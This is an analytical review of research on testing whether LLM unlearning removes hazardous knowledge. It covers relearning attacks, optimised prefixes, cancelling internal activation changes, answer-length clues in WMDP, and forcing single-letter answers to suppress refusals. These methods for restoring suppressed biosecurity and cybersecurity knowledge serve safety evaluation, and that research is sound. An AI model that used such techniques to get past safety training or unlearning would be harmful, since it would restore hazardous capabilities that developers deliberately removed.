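In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn facts, then attacked it by retraining it on other facts from the same field. They also looked for clues to the right answers in the cybersecurity questions. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, and in 14% of the other seven.

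Those percentages represent 11 of 21 questions and one of seven. One more long right answer among the seven would have doubled the second figure. If length made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 9% of the time. Sondej and Yang found the pattern by showing the results to a language model and asking what set the questions apart, then tested the pattern on the same questions, so coincidence is more likely than the 9% suggests.

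Their individual examples are more persuasive. One question asks what a software-testing tool's "max_len" setting does, and only the right answer mentions a maximum length. Sondej and Yang had kept only questions on which the original model did at least as well as chance, to make sure there was knowledge to remove. A question like this one would pass that filter whether or not the model knew anything about the tool.

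### Answers learned from other text

WMDP comes with a forget set, a collection of texts on biology and cybersecurity that developers can use for unlearning. If a model had learned the answers from these texts, removing their influence should lower its accuracy to about 25%. In *SHRED*, a paper that proposes an unlearning method, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked whether the texts contain the answers.

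They searched the texts for the longer words in each right answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. A shared word doesn't mean that the text teaches the answer, so they read five of the cybersecurity matches. One question was about protecting a return address in a program's memory, but the matching text used "address" to mean a network hardware address. Another question asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out by following the code. Only one of the five texts taught something that would help answer the question.

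Hu and colleagues roughly estimate that the forget set teaches the answers to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions, but five matches are far too few for such an estimate. A fifth of 46% is about 9%, but finding one genuine match in five is compatible with a true share of genuine matches anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The texts could therefore teach the answers to anywhere from almost none of the questions to about a third. The word search can also miss a text that gives the answer in different words. Still, it seems safe to conclude that many of the cybersecurity questions don't depend on the forget set.

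This conclusion is convenient for Hu and colleagues, because their method, SHRED, lowered accuracy on these questions by only three to five points. They say the drop is small because SHRED targets what the texts contain, whereas methods that lower accuracy more also disrupt the model's reasoning about the whole field.

Answers to the biology questions seem to depend more on the forget set, which, according to O'Brien and colleagues, includes papers that WMDP's developers used to write the questions. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering also lowered accuracy on the robust biology questions, so at least some of the answers came from text of this kind.

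A right answer to a question that the forget set doesn't cover is poor evidence that unlearning failed to remove the texts in that set. It may still be a problem for a developer who wanted the model to be ignorant of the subject. Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction and regard WMDP as a useful test of whether a model has kept its abilities in a hazardous field.

#### Comparing with a model that never saw the text

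Some benchmarks supply a comparison model trained without the forget set. For MUSE-Books, which uses chapters of Harry Potter, Hu and colleagues report that the model trained on the chapters gave the right answers an average probability of 0.59, and the comparison model still gave them 0.29. Both models build on Llama 2, whose original training may well have included the books or discussions of them.

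An unlearned model that scores 0.29 on this test has therefore done about as well as the comparison model. Two of the methods tested produced models that scored almost zero, but those models also scored zero on questions about the text they were supposed to keep, so they had lost much more than their knowledge of Harry Potter.

TOFU, another benchmark, avoids the problem of outside sources by using invented authors. In one example, an author's correct birth date is June 9, 1951. The comparison model, which was not trained on this author, answered August 12, 1971. A model unlearned with SHRED gave March 25, 1951, and one unlearned with another method gave April 17, 1951. Hu and colleagues count both unlearned models as having forgotten the date, though both gave the right year. This may be a coincidence, but marking answers only as right or wrong could miss partly retained knowledge.

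### What happens when a test demands a letter

Refusals can also make an ordinary model seem to know less than it does. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied how the multiple-choice format affects refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, neither of which had been through unlearning. One version of the test gave the options and required a single letter. The other required the models to answer in their own words without seeing the options, which meant rewording about 830 questions.

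Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in just over 1%. When the prompt required a multiple-choice letter, refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama refused most of the time in open-ended form. Llama picked the right letter about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused, so its refusals were weak evidence that it didn't know the answer.

Epifantsev and colleagues then varied the prompt to find what caused the change. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly by letter. Nearly all of Llama's refusals begin with "I". When the prompt listed the options without an instruction to answer by letter, the probability that Llama would begin this way was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the right letter to about 0.75.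 Just telling the model that the question was multiple-choice had little effect. The instruction to reply with a letter suppressed the refusals more than the presence of options did.

The researchers also looked for an explanation in the models' layers, which process a prompt in sequence. When the prompt required a letter as the answer, the correct letter suddenly became likely between layers 15 and 18 in Llama. In open-ended answers, signs of a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11. This suggests that settling on a letter prevents a refusal from developing.

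To test that idea, they switched off the ten components of Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of the right letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off randomly chosen components had almost no effect. These results support the explanation, but the changes were small, and refusals didn't return in Qwen.

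A high WMDP score therefore shows that a model can pick out the right answers, but not that it would give them in reply to an ordinary question. This is partly an advantage for testing unlearning, because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that has forgotten, and requiring it to choose a letter helps to tell the two apart. But the question format has to be the same before and after the attack. If a tester asks the unlearned model open-ended questions before the attack and requires letters afterward, some of the apparent recovery may just be a drop in refusals. We can't tell from this study how large that effect would be, because neither model had undergone unlearning.

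#### Letting the model say that it doesn't know

Demanding a letter also forces a model to guess when it doesn't know. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, suggest borrowing methods from education that discourage guessing:

- The model states its confidence in each option.
- The model may leave a question blank and loses marks for a wrong answer.
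- The model crosses out options that it believes are wrong and stops when it is unsure.

With four options, a penalty of a third of a mark for each wrong answer makes random guessing earn zero on average, because ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0. If the model answers every question, its average mark equals *k* in the formula above, so the penalty doesn't solve the problem of clues. Always choosing the longest option would still earn an average of 0.28 marks per biology question.

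A penalty also helps only if the model uses the blank option. Epifantsev and colleagues cite a study in which models with alignment training tended to pick an option even when every option was wrong.

Balepur and colleagues also recommend having models write short answers without seeing any options. That removes the clues and most of the benefit of guessing. But the model may then refuse, and somebody has to judge whether its wording matches the right answer.

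### Completing text that was removed

Reproducing a long passage word for word seems to be much better evidence of memory than picking the right multiple-choice answer. If a model sees the first half of a passage and writes the second half exactly, luck is a very unlikely explanation. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether such a completion proves that the passage was in the training data.

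1. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text.
2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded where it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 documents.
3. They deleted these 50-token passages wherever they appeared in the training data.
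4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained and repeated the test.

In the first version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies of the passages. The new model still completed about 40% of them, and the share was similar across model sizes. In the strictest version, they deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and the new model completed about 1%.

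Deleting exact copies removed only about 0.05% of the training text, while the stricter five-token rule removed about 31%. Much of that 31% was presumably unrelated to the passages apart from a common phrase.

#### Why the models could still complete them

Liu and colleagues found several reasons. Many passages had near-duplicates, which differed by a few words and so survived the search for exact copies. One passage, from a website about surnames, contains a question about where the Irish McSweeney family came from, followed by a description of its coat of arms. The site has nearly identical pages for other families, and a model can learn the template from those and fill in the name. Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen passages and found near-duplicates of every one.

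Shorter pieces of a passage can also survive in different places. A rule that deletes text only when it shares 20 consecutive tokens with the passage leaves all shorter overlaps, and a model may be able to reconstruct the passage from them.

Other passages were predictable, such as a list that counts in Roman numerals. These made up a larger share of the remaining completions as the matching became stricter. Models trained on different text could also complete more of them, which is good evidence that the completions didn't depend on one particular document.

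In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on many damaged copies of a short text that was too recent for the models to have seen. Even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original from copies with about half of the tokens replaced at random. The copies together contained all of the original, though none contained a long stretch of it. A search for long matching stretches would have found nothing, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that a model never had access to the text.

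#### Completion and extraction

Liu and colleagues distinguish completion from extraction. A model completes a passage if it produces the rest when given the beginning. Extraction also requires proof that the passage was in the model's training data. The model retrained without the deleted passages completed 40% of them, but these completions don't count as extraction because the passages weren't in its training data.

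Whether a model remembered or guessed affects how to score unlearning, which ideally leaves a model that behaves as if it had never seen the text. Suppose a model can complete 1,000 passages before unlearning and 450 afterward. If a model retrained without the passages would complete 400, only about 50 of the 450 completions suggest that unlearning fell short of the ideal. Counting all 450 as failures would overstate the failure rate at 45%.

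If the developer wants the model never to produce the passages, all 450 completions are failures, and so are the retrained model's 400. Liu and colleagues warn that unlearning alone may not achieve this, so the developer might also need to block the output in some other way.

#### A replication with a higher rate

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-copy version of the experiment with OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose training data is public. They chose 1,000 passages that the original model could complete, replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of one, and retrained the model on 210 billion tokens. The new model completed 74.4% of the passages.

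Bordt and Pawelczyk ran nine other experiments in the same training run to save money, and checked that none of them had put the passages back. The replication confirms that deleting exact copies often isn't enough. But they didn't test whether looser matching would lower the rate to 1%.

Many of the passages the original OLMo model had memorised were software licences and other standard wording, which appears across the web with small changes. That probably helps explain the high rate. Removing a text that exists in only one or two places would leave fewer near-duplicates behind, so neither 40% nor 74% is a good estimate of how often a model would reproduce a rare hazardous document after that document was removed.

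## Did the test recover the knowledge or put it there?

A right answer after an attack can mislead even if the model neither guessed it nor found a clue to it, because the attack may have supplied the knowledge. This doubt applies to one of the results that made unlearning look shallow. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied Zephyr-7B, an open model. It scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after unlearning with RMU, a method that makes a model's internal activity noisy when it processes hazardous text. They then trained the unlearned model briefly on five samples of text, and its score rose to 62.4%.

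A relearning test like this one retrains an unlearned model on some data to see whether the knowledge returns. The rise of 32.5 points means the model answered about 410 more of the 1,273 questions correctly. Five training samples can hardly contain that many answers, so the weights seem to have held most of the knowledge before the retraining.

The five samples came from WMDP's forget set, so they could have taught the model a few answers directly. But ten samples from the retain set, which contains knowledge the model should keep, such as general biology, worked nearly as well. The table also includes NPO, an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely, and ordinary refusal training on the same subjects.

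| Accuracy on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Retraining on 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Retraining on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling internal changes | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The last two attacks do not change the weights. In one, the researchers worked out how unlearning had shifted the model's internal activity on average and cancelled that shift while the model ran. In the other, a program searched for text that would bring back the right answers when placed before a question. Łucki and colleagues argue that such an attack can only reach knowledge that is still in the weights. They conclude that current unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does.

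### Could the test have taught the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, dispute that inference. They don't claim that unlearning works, only that the usual attacks can't settle whether it does, because both retraining and prompting can put new information into a model. They call this information injection. (They also describe the five samples behind the 62.4% as retain-set text, which is a slip, though the 61.6% result would have served their purpose equally well.)

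Their first experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's 200 fictional authors were invented. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so a similar rise in an unlearned model isn't enough to show that unlearning failed.

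Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental regularities in TOFU. For example, the author born in Kuwait City is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and a model that learns to match names with birthplaces can rule out some options. Phi-1.5 may also have just become better at multiple-choice questions. The paper describes each question as about a different person, but there are ten questions per author. If the split put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets, the model could have learned facts about that author from the training questions, which could also explain the rise.

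#### How much can a prefix carry?

For prefixes, Feng and colleagues make an argument from information theory. A prefix of 100 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Łucki and colleagues' prefix brought accuracy to nearly 55% on roughly 1,300 four-option questions. Each answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to write down, so writing down 55% of them takes about

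1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

The prefix therefore had enough capacity to store the answers, and Feng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the prefix reactivated old knowledge or introduced new knowledge.

The second figure is too high, and correcting it helps their case. A model with no information can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, then by a standard result on lossy coding, a message of about 380 bits could be enough to get 55% of 1,300 such answers right.

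But having room for the answers doesn't mean that the prefix contained them, since any 100-token text has the same capacity. The search would have needed access to the answers to write them into the prefix, and Łucki and colleagues ran it on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also compared the unlearned model with the original, which can give many of the answers, but only on those six questions. The unlearned model would also have had to use a strange string as an answer key, which nobody had trained it to do.

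Feng and colleagues' other evidence is an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had not been through unlearning. They trained a copy on the biology test until it overfitted to the questions. They then used that copy and seven of the questions to search for a prefix, and gave the prefix to the original model. Its accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

They interpret this as injection, which is possible because the copy had trained on all the answers. But the search used only seven questions, and there are simpler explanations. A small model may know more biology than its score suggests, or a prefix may make it rely more on clues in the options, such as their length. Training the copy on a false answer key could help separate these explanations. If the resulting prefix moved the ordinary model towards the false answers, the prefix must have carried them.

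The experiment shows that a prefix can add 14 points to the score of a model that never went through unlearning. The prefix attack on the RMU model added 24 points, and some of that gain may not have come from undoing the unlearning. We can't tell how much, because the two experiments used different models.

The objection is weaker against the other attacks on the RMU model. Retraining on five samples, retraining on ten different ones and cancelling the internal changes all brought its score to between 61.6% and 64.7%, and the original model had scored 64.4%. If these attacks had taught the model new facts, there would be no obvious reason for all three to end up near the original model's score.

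#### Letters and sentences

Feng and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. With the prefix, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when they checked the text it produced. Based on this, they say such attacks may overstate what the model knows by improving only its multiple-choice accuracy.

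How damaging this is depends on how the 26.3% was measured. The paper describes the measurement in one place as open-ended generation and elsewhere as closer to choosing the most probable of the four answer texts. If the model was choosing among four texts, 26.3% is about what guessing would give. If it was writing answers freely, the score would be far above chance, because a technical answer is hard to guess without seeing the options. An attack designed to restore correct answer letters may also miss knowledge that a different attack could restore as text.

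Retraining results similarly depended on the scoring method. The retrained models came close to the original model's accuracy when scored by answer letters, but not when scored by the probability of the answer texts, and the gap was largest for NPO. Models also tended to need fewer retraining samples when the data's format matched the one used for unlearning. A tester who retrains in a different format could therefore see little recovery and wrongly credit the unlearning method.

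Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report results in several formats and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. They acknowledge that their measures are rough. A budget measured in bits of capacity would have the same weakness as the prefix argument, because it would count a useless prefix the same as one of the same length that contains the answers.

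A more direct check is to run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 55%, and raises the score of a comparable model that never had the knowledge from 30% to 45%. Only the 10-point difference is evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, attacked both unlearned models and a model retrained without the forgotten images. After the attack, every unlearned model produced fewer forgotten images than the retrained model when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were photographs of celebrities. These were single runs, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. Without the retrained model for comparison, though, any return of the forgotten images might have looked like a failure to unlearn.

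### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a relearning test that largely avoids injection. They begin by defining removal. Let θ be the model's weights before unlearning, *U*(θ) the weights afterwards, and *Y* the answer to some question. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

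*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If it had been 1949, the original model would have learned 1949. After perfect unlearning, the weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, so nobody could work out the year from them.

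Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Split them at random into a set *T*, which the attacker may see, and a set *V*, which the attacker may not.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on *T*.
5. Test it on *V*.

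Retraining the model on some of the facts, *T*, should bring back the others, *V*, if the method only taught the model to withhold them, but not if it removed them. In most relearning tests, a larger retraining set is more likely to teach the model the answers. Here the attacker can use hundreds of facts, because none of them reveals an answer in *V*.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in *T* and 157 in *V*. Besides RMU, they tried training the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text (gradient difference) and training it on wrong answers. Three of their datasets contain facts the model learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and part of WMDP. They cut WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 to remove near-duplicates and questions that test a shared skill.

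Their measure of success is

recovery rate = (accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same retraining).

Retraining the original model as well controls for any benefit from practising the question format. For all three methods and all three sets, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%.

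The figure slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored 52.8% after the attack. Correcting for guessing would lower those scores to about 47% and 37%, so the attack would still have restored 79% of the knowledge.

#### The control

The design depends on *T* and *V* being independent, and Deeb and Roger checked this with a fourth set that paired random names with random birth years. They took a model that had never been trained on any of these birthdays, retrained it on *T* and tested it on *V*. The highest score they could get was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Because they picked out the highest score, luck may account for much of the gap.

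This control rules out injection for the birthdays, but the 88% figure comes from the other three sets. Those sets have no equivalent control, because it would require a model that had never read about the events of the twentieth century. Their independence depends on how Deeb and Roger built them. The set of years looks safest. In the published example, the options for when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978, so a model can't guess the answer from the length of an option or a rough sense of history. The trimmed WMDP questions may still contain such clues, which retraining could have taught the model to use.

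#### Facts learned late

The birthdays also gave a different result from the other sets. The model had to learn them in an extra round of training (fine-tuning) before unlearning. Retraining still recovered most of them after unlearning with RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that rate is barely above the score of the model never trained on them, so these two methods may have removed most of the birthdays.

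An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays. The facts were supposed to be independent, but a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, which reversed the conclusion.

Some researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to undo. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, as TOFU does, will make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from the original training. Invented facts let testers compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on them, but such facts may not behave like the hazardous knowledge that developers want to remove.

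#### Why failure to recover proves less

High accuracy on *V* is strong evidence that the weights still held the facts. The retraining data didn't include them, nobody could work them out from it, and luck would rarely move the average of two runs by more than about five points.

Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the facts may be gone or the attacker may have chosen poor settings for the retraining. Deeb and Roger encountered the second problem when they tested a published method designed to resist retraining. They had to try more settings than they had needed for other methods before they matched the accuracy of a retrained original model. They add that a model could in principle store each fact in a separate place, in which case recovering the facts in *T* might not help recover those in *V*.

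The researchers tested whether their attack could find knowledge they knew was present by hiding facts in a model. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, which cut accuracy on the chosen birthdays to 35% but left accuracy on other people's birthdays at 82%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The attack can therefore detect when facts have been hidden quite selectively, though this was an artificial case.

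The test also can't cover everything developers might want to remove. It needs separate facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces.

### What the retraining text has to look like

Relearning often works with text that contains none of the missing facts. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, describes models that regained biosecurity knowledge after training on harmless general text. It attributes the recovery to similarity of topic, with text closer to the unlearned subject restoring more knowledge.

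Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR trained each model for one pass through its retraining text, so models given longer texts received more updates. When Yoon and colleagues allowed the same number of updates for every text and took the best result reached during retraining, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum" placeholder text did about as well as passages about Harry.

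Nobody can learn about Harry Potter from placeholder text, so injection can't explain that result, but the measure of recovery might. The measure was a version of ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, with the original model's answer as the reference. A damaged model that starts writing normal sentences again would score higher without knowing any more. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how poorly this measure tracks facts. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the correct answer "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17.

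Yoon and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on TOFU, where the facts are names. They took a Llama 2 model trained on all 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. Then they tested whether it could give those authors' full names when a question described each author, usually by place and date of birth. They retrained it on one of two sets:

- other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote;
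- questions in the same form ("What is the full name of the author born in ...?") about different authors.

The set with the same form restored more names than the questions about the right authors did under all three unlearning methods tested. In one case, it restored names after a few updates, while the questions about the right authors never restored any.

They also retrained a model that had learned about every author except those ten. It produced none of the names, whichever set they used and however long they trained it, even though the on-topic set contains the names. One answer in that set states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but the model didn't learn his name well enough to give it when asked.

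Feng and colleagues had seen a never-trained model improve on questions about the same invented authors. The results probably differ because Feng's questions offered four options, so a model could gain from partial clues, whereas Yoon and colleagues counted only an exact full name. So how much knowledge a relearning test appears to inject depends partly on how easy its questions are to guess.

Yoon and colleagues explain the effect of wording by separating each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is ...") and the name itself. As unlearning went on, the model's error on the template grew faster than its error on the name. Unlearning had mostly made the model less likely to begin the sentence. Training it on the same sentence about other people restored the template, and the model then produced the name as well.

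They then reworded the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model couldn't just suppress one template. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining on the same-form questions brought back no names. This improves on the earlier failure, but it is weaker evidence that the names were gone, because the rewording also made the retraining questions less similar to the ones used for unlearning. Their similarity score, based on how many character edits it takes to turn one question into another, fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

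### When little comes back

A low recovery figure may reflect what unlearning did to the rest of the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used 11 methods to make Llama 3.1 8B unlearn the WMDP material, then ran the same relearning attack on each resulting model. They sorted the models by how unlearning had changed them internally.

| Effect of unlearning | Number of methods | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
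|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on the target subject, little on general text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on general text too | 3 | 0 to 1.2 |

The models in the top and bottom rows regained the least accuracy, but that doesn't show they resisted the attack best. The three in the top row had barely lost any accuracy, so they had little to regain. The three in the bottom row had lost much of their general ability, and their accuracy on hazardous questions had fallen to about the level of guessing. RMU regained 27 points, but unlike the bottom three, it was still a working model.

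To tell these cases apart, Ataee and Triantafillou measure how sensitive the model is to each of its weights. For weight θᵢ they compute

*Fᵢ* = the average of (∂*L* / ∂θᵢ)²,

where *L* is the model's error in predicting a piece of text and the average runs over a collection of texts. They compare these values before and after unlearning, separately for hazardous text, for harmless text on neighbouring subjects and for general text. In the broken models, the values for general text had shifted by 11% to 15%. In the five models in the middle row, they had shifted by at most 2.2%.

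The paper's comparison shows that an ordinary test of general knowledge would also have exposed the broken models, so testers don't need the internal measure for that. The measure may be more useful for finding subtler damage to a model's knowledge of related subjects. Ataee and Triantafillou say it measures change in the model and can't show that knowledge has gone.

The number of points regained is also a poor way to compare methods that start from different levels. If unlearning lowers one model's accuracy to 30% and another's to 45%, and retraining raises both to 50%, the first regains 20 points and the second only five, even though both end at the same accuracy. To avoid this problem, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves each model at many stages of unlearning and compares stages at which the accuracies are almost the same. It then applies Deeb and Roger's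 attack and compares accuracy on the held-out facts.

#### A method that seems to hold

Singh and colleagues report some of the lowest recovery figures for a model that still works well. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the facts it should forget, while keeping its other answers the same. They tested it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster. The questions ask for names, dates and places, and are not multiple-choice. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed all 15 rewordings of the question, both with and without other questions and answers placed before it. Before unlearning, the model scored 76% on this measure.

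They then retrained each unlearned model either on unrelated general knowledge or on 400 questions about related events.

| Method and number of unlearning steps | After unlearning | Retrained on unrelated facts | Retrained on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

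The 400-step JensUn model still worked. On everyday requests, a judge preferred its replies to the original model's about half the time. The related questions were also similar in style to the forgotten ones, and Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that this similarity should have helped the attack.

In a harder test, Singh and colleagues let the attacker retrain the model on the forgotten questions for two of the five subjects, then tested it on the other three. The model correctly answered 3 of 60 held-out questions after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. When the attacker retrained it on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 Salem questions, it correctly answered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10, respectively. These last three samples are very small, and one right answer in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

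Retraining recovered much less here than the 88% that Deeb and Roger found, but the experiments differ in more than the unlearning method. Retraining also recovered far less after RMU here than in the multiple-choice tests, which suggests that the open questions or the choice of facts account for part of the difference. Singh and colleagues searched for the most effective length of retraining but report only one learning rate. Deeb and Roger had to search widely over both to get past a method built to resist retraining.

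The two JensUn rows in the table are another reason for caution. After 200 steps of unlearning, the model failed every question about the material it was meant to forget, in every wording, yet retraining on related facts raised its score to 23%. Another 200 steps barely changed the score before retraining but cut the score after retraining to 3%. The extra steps may have removed the remaining knowledge, or they may have left it in a form that this particular retraining couldn't recover.
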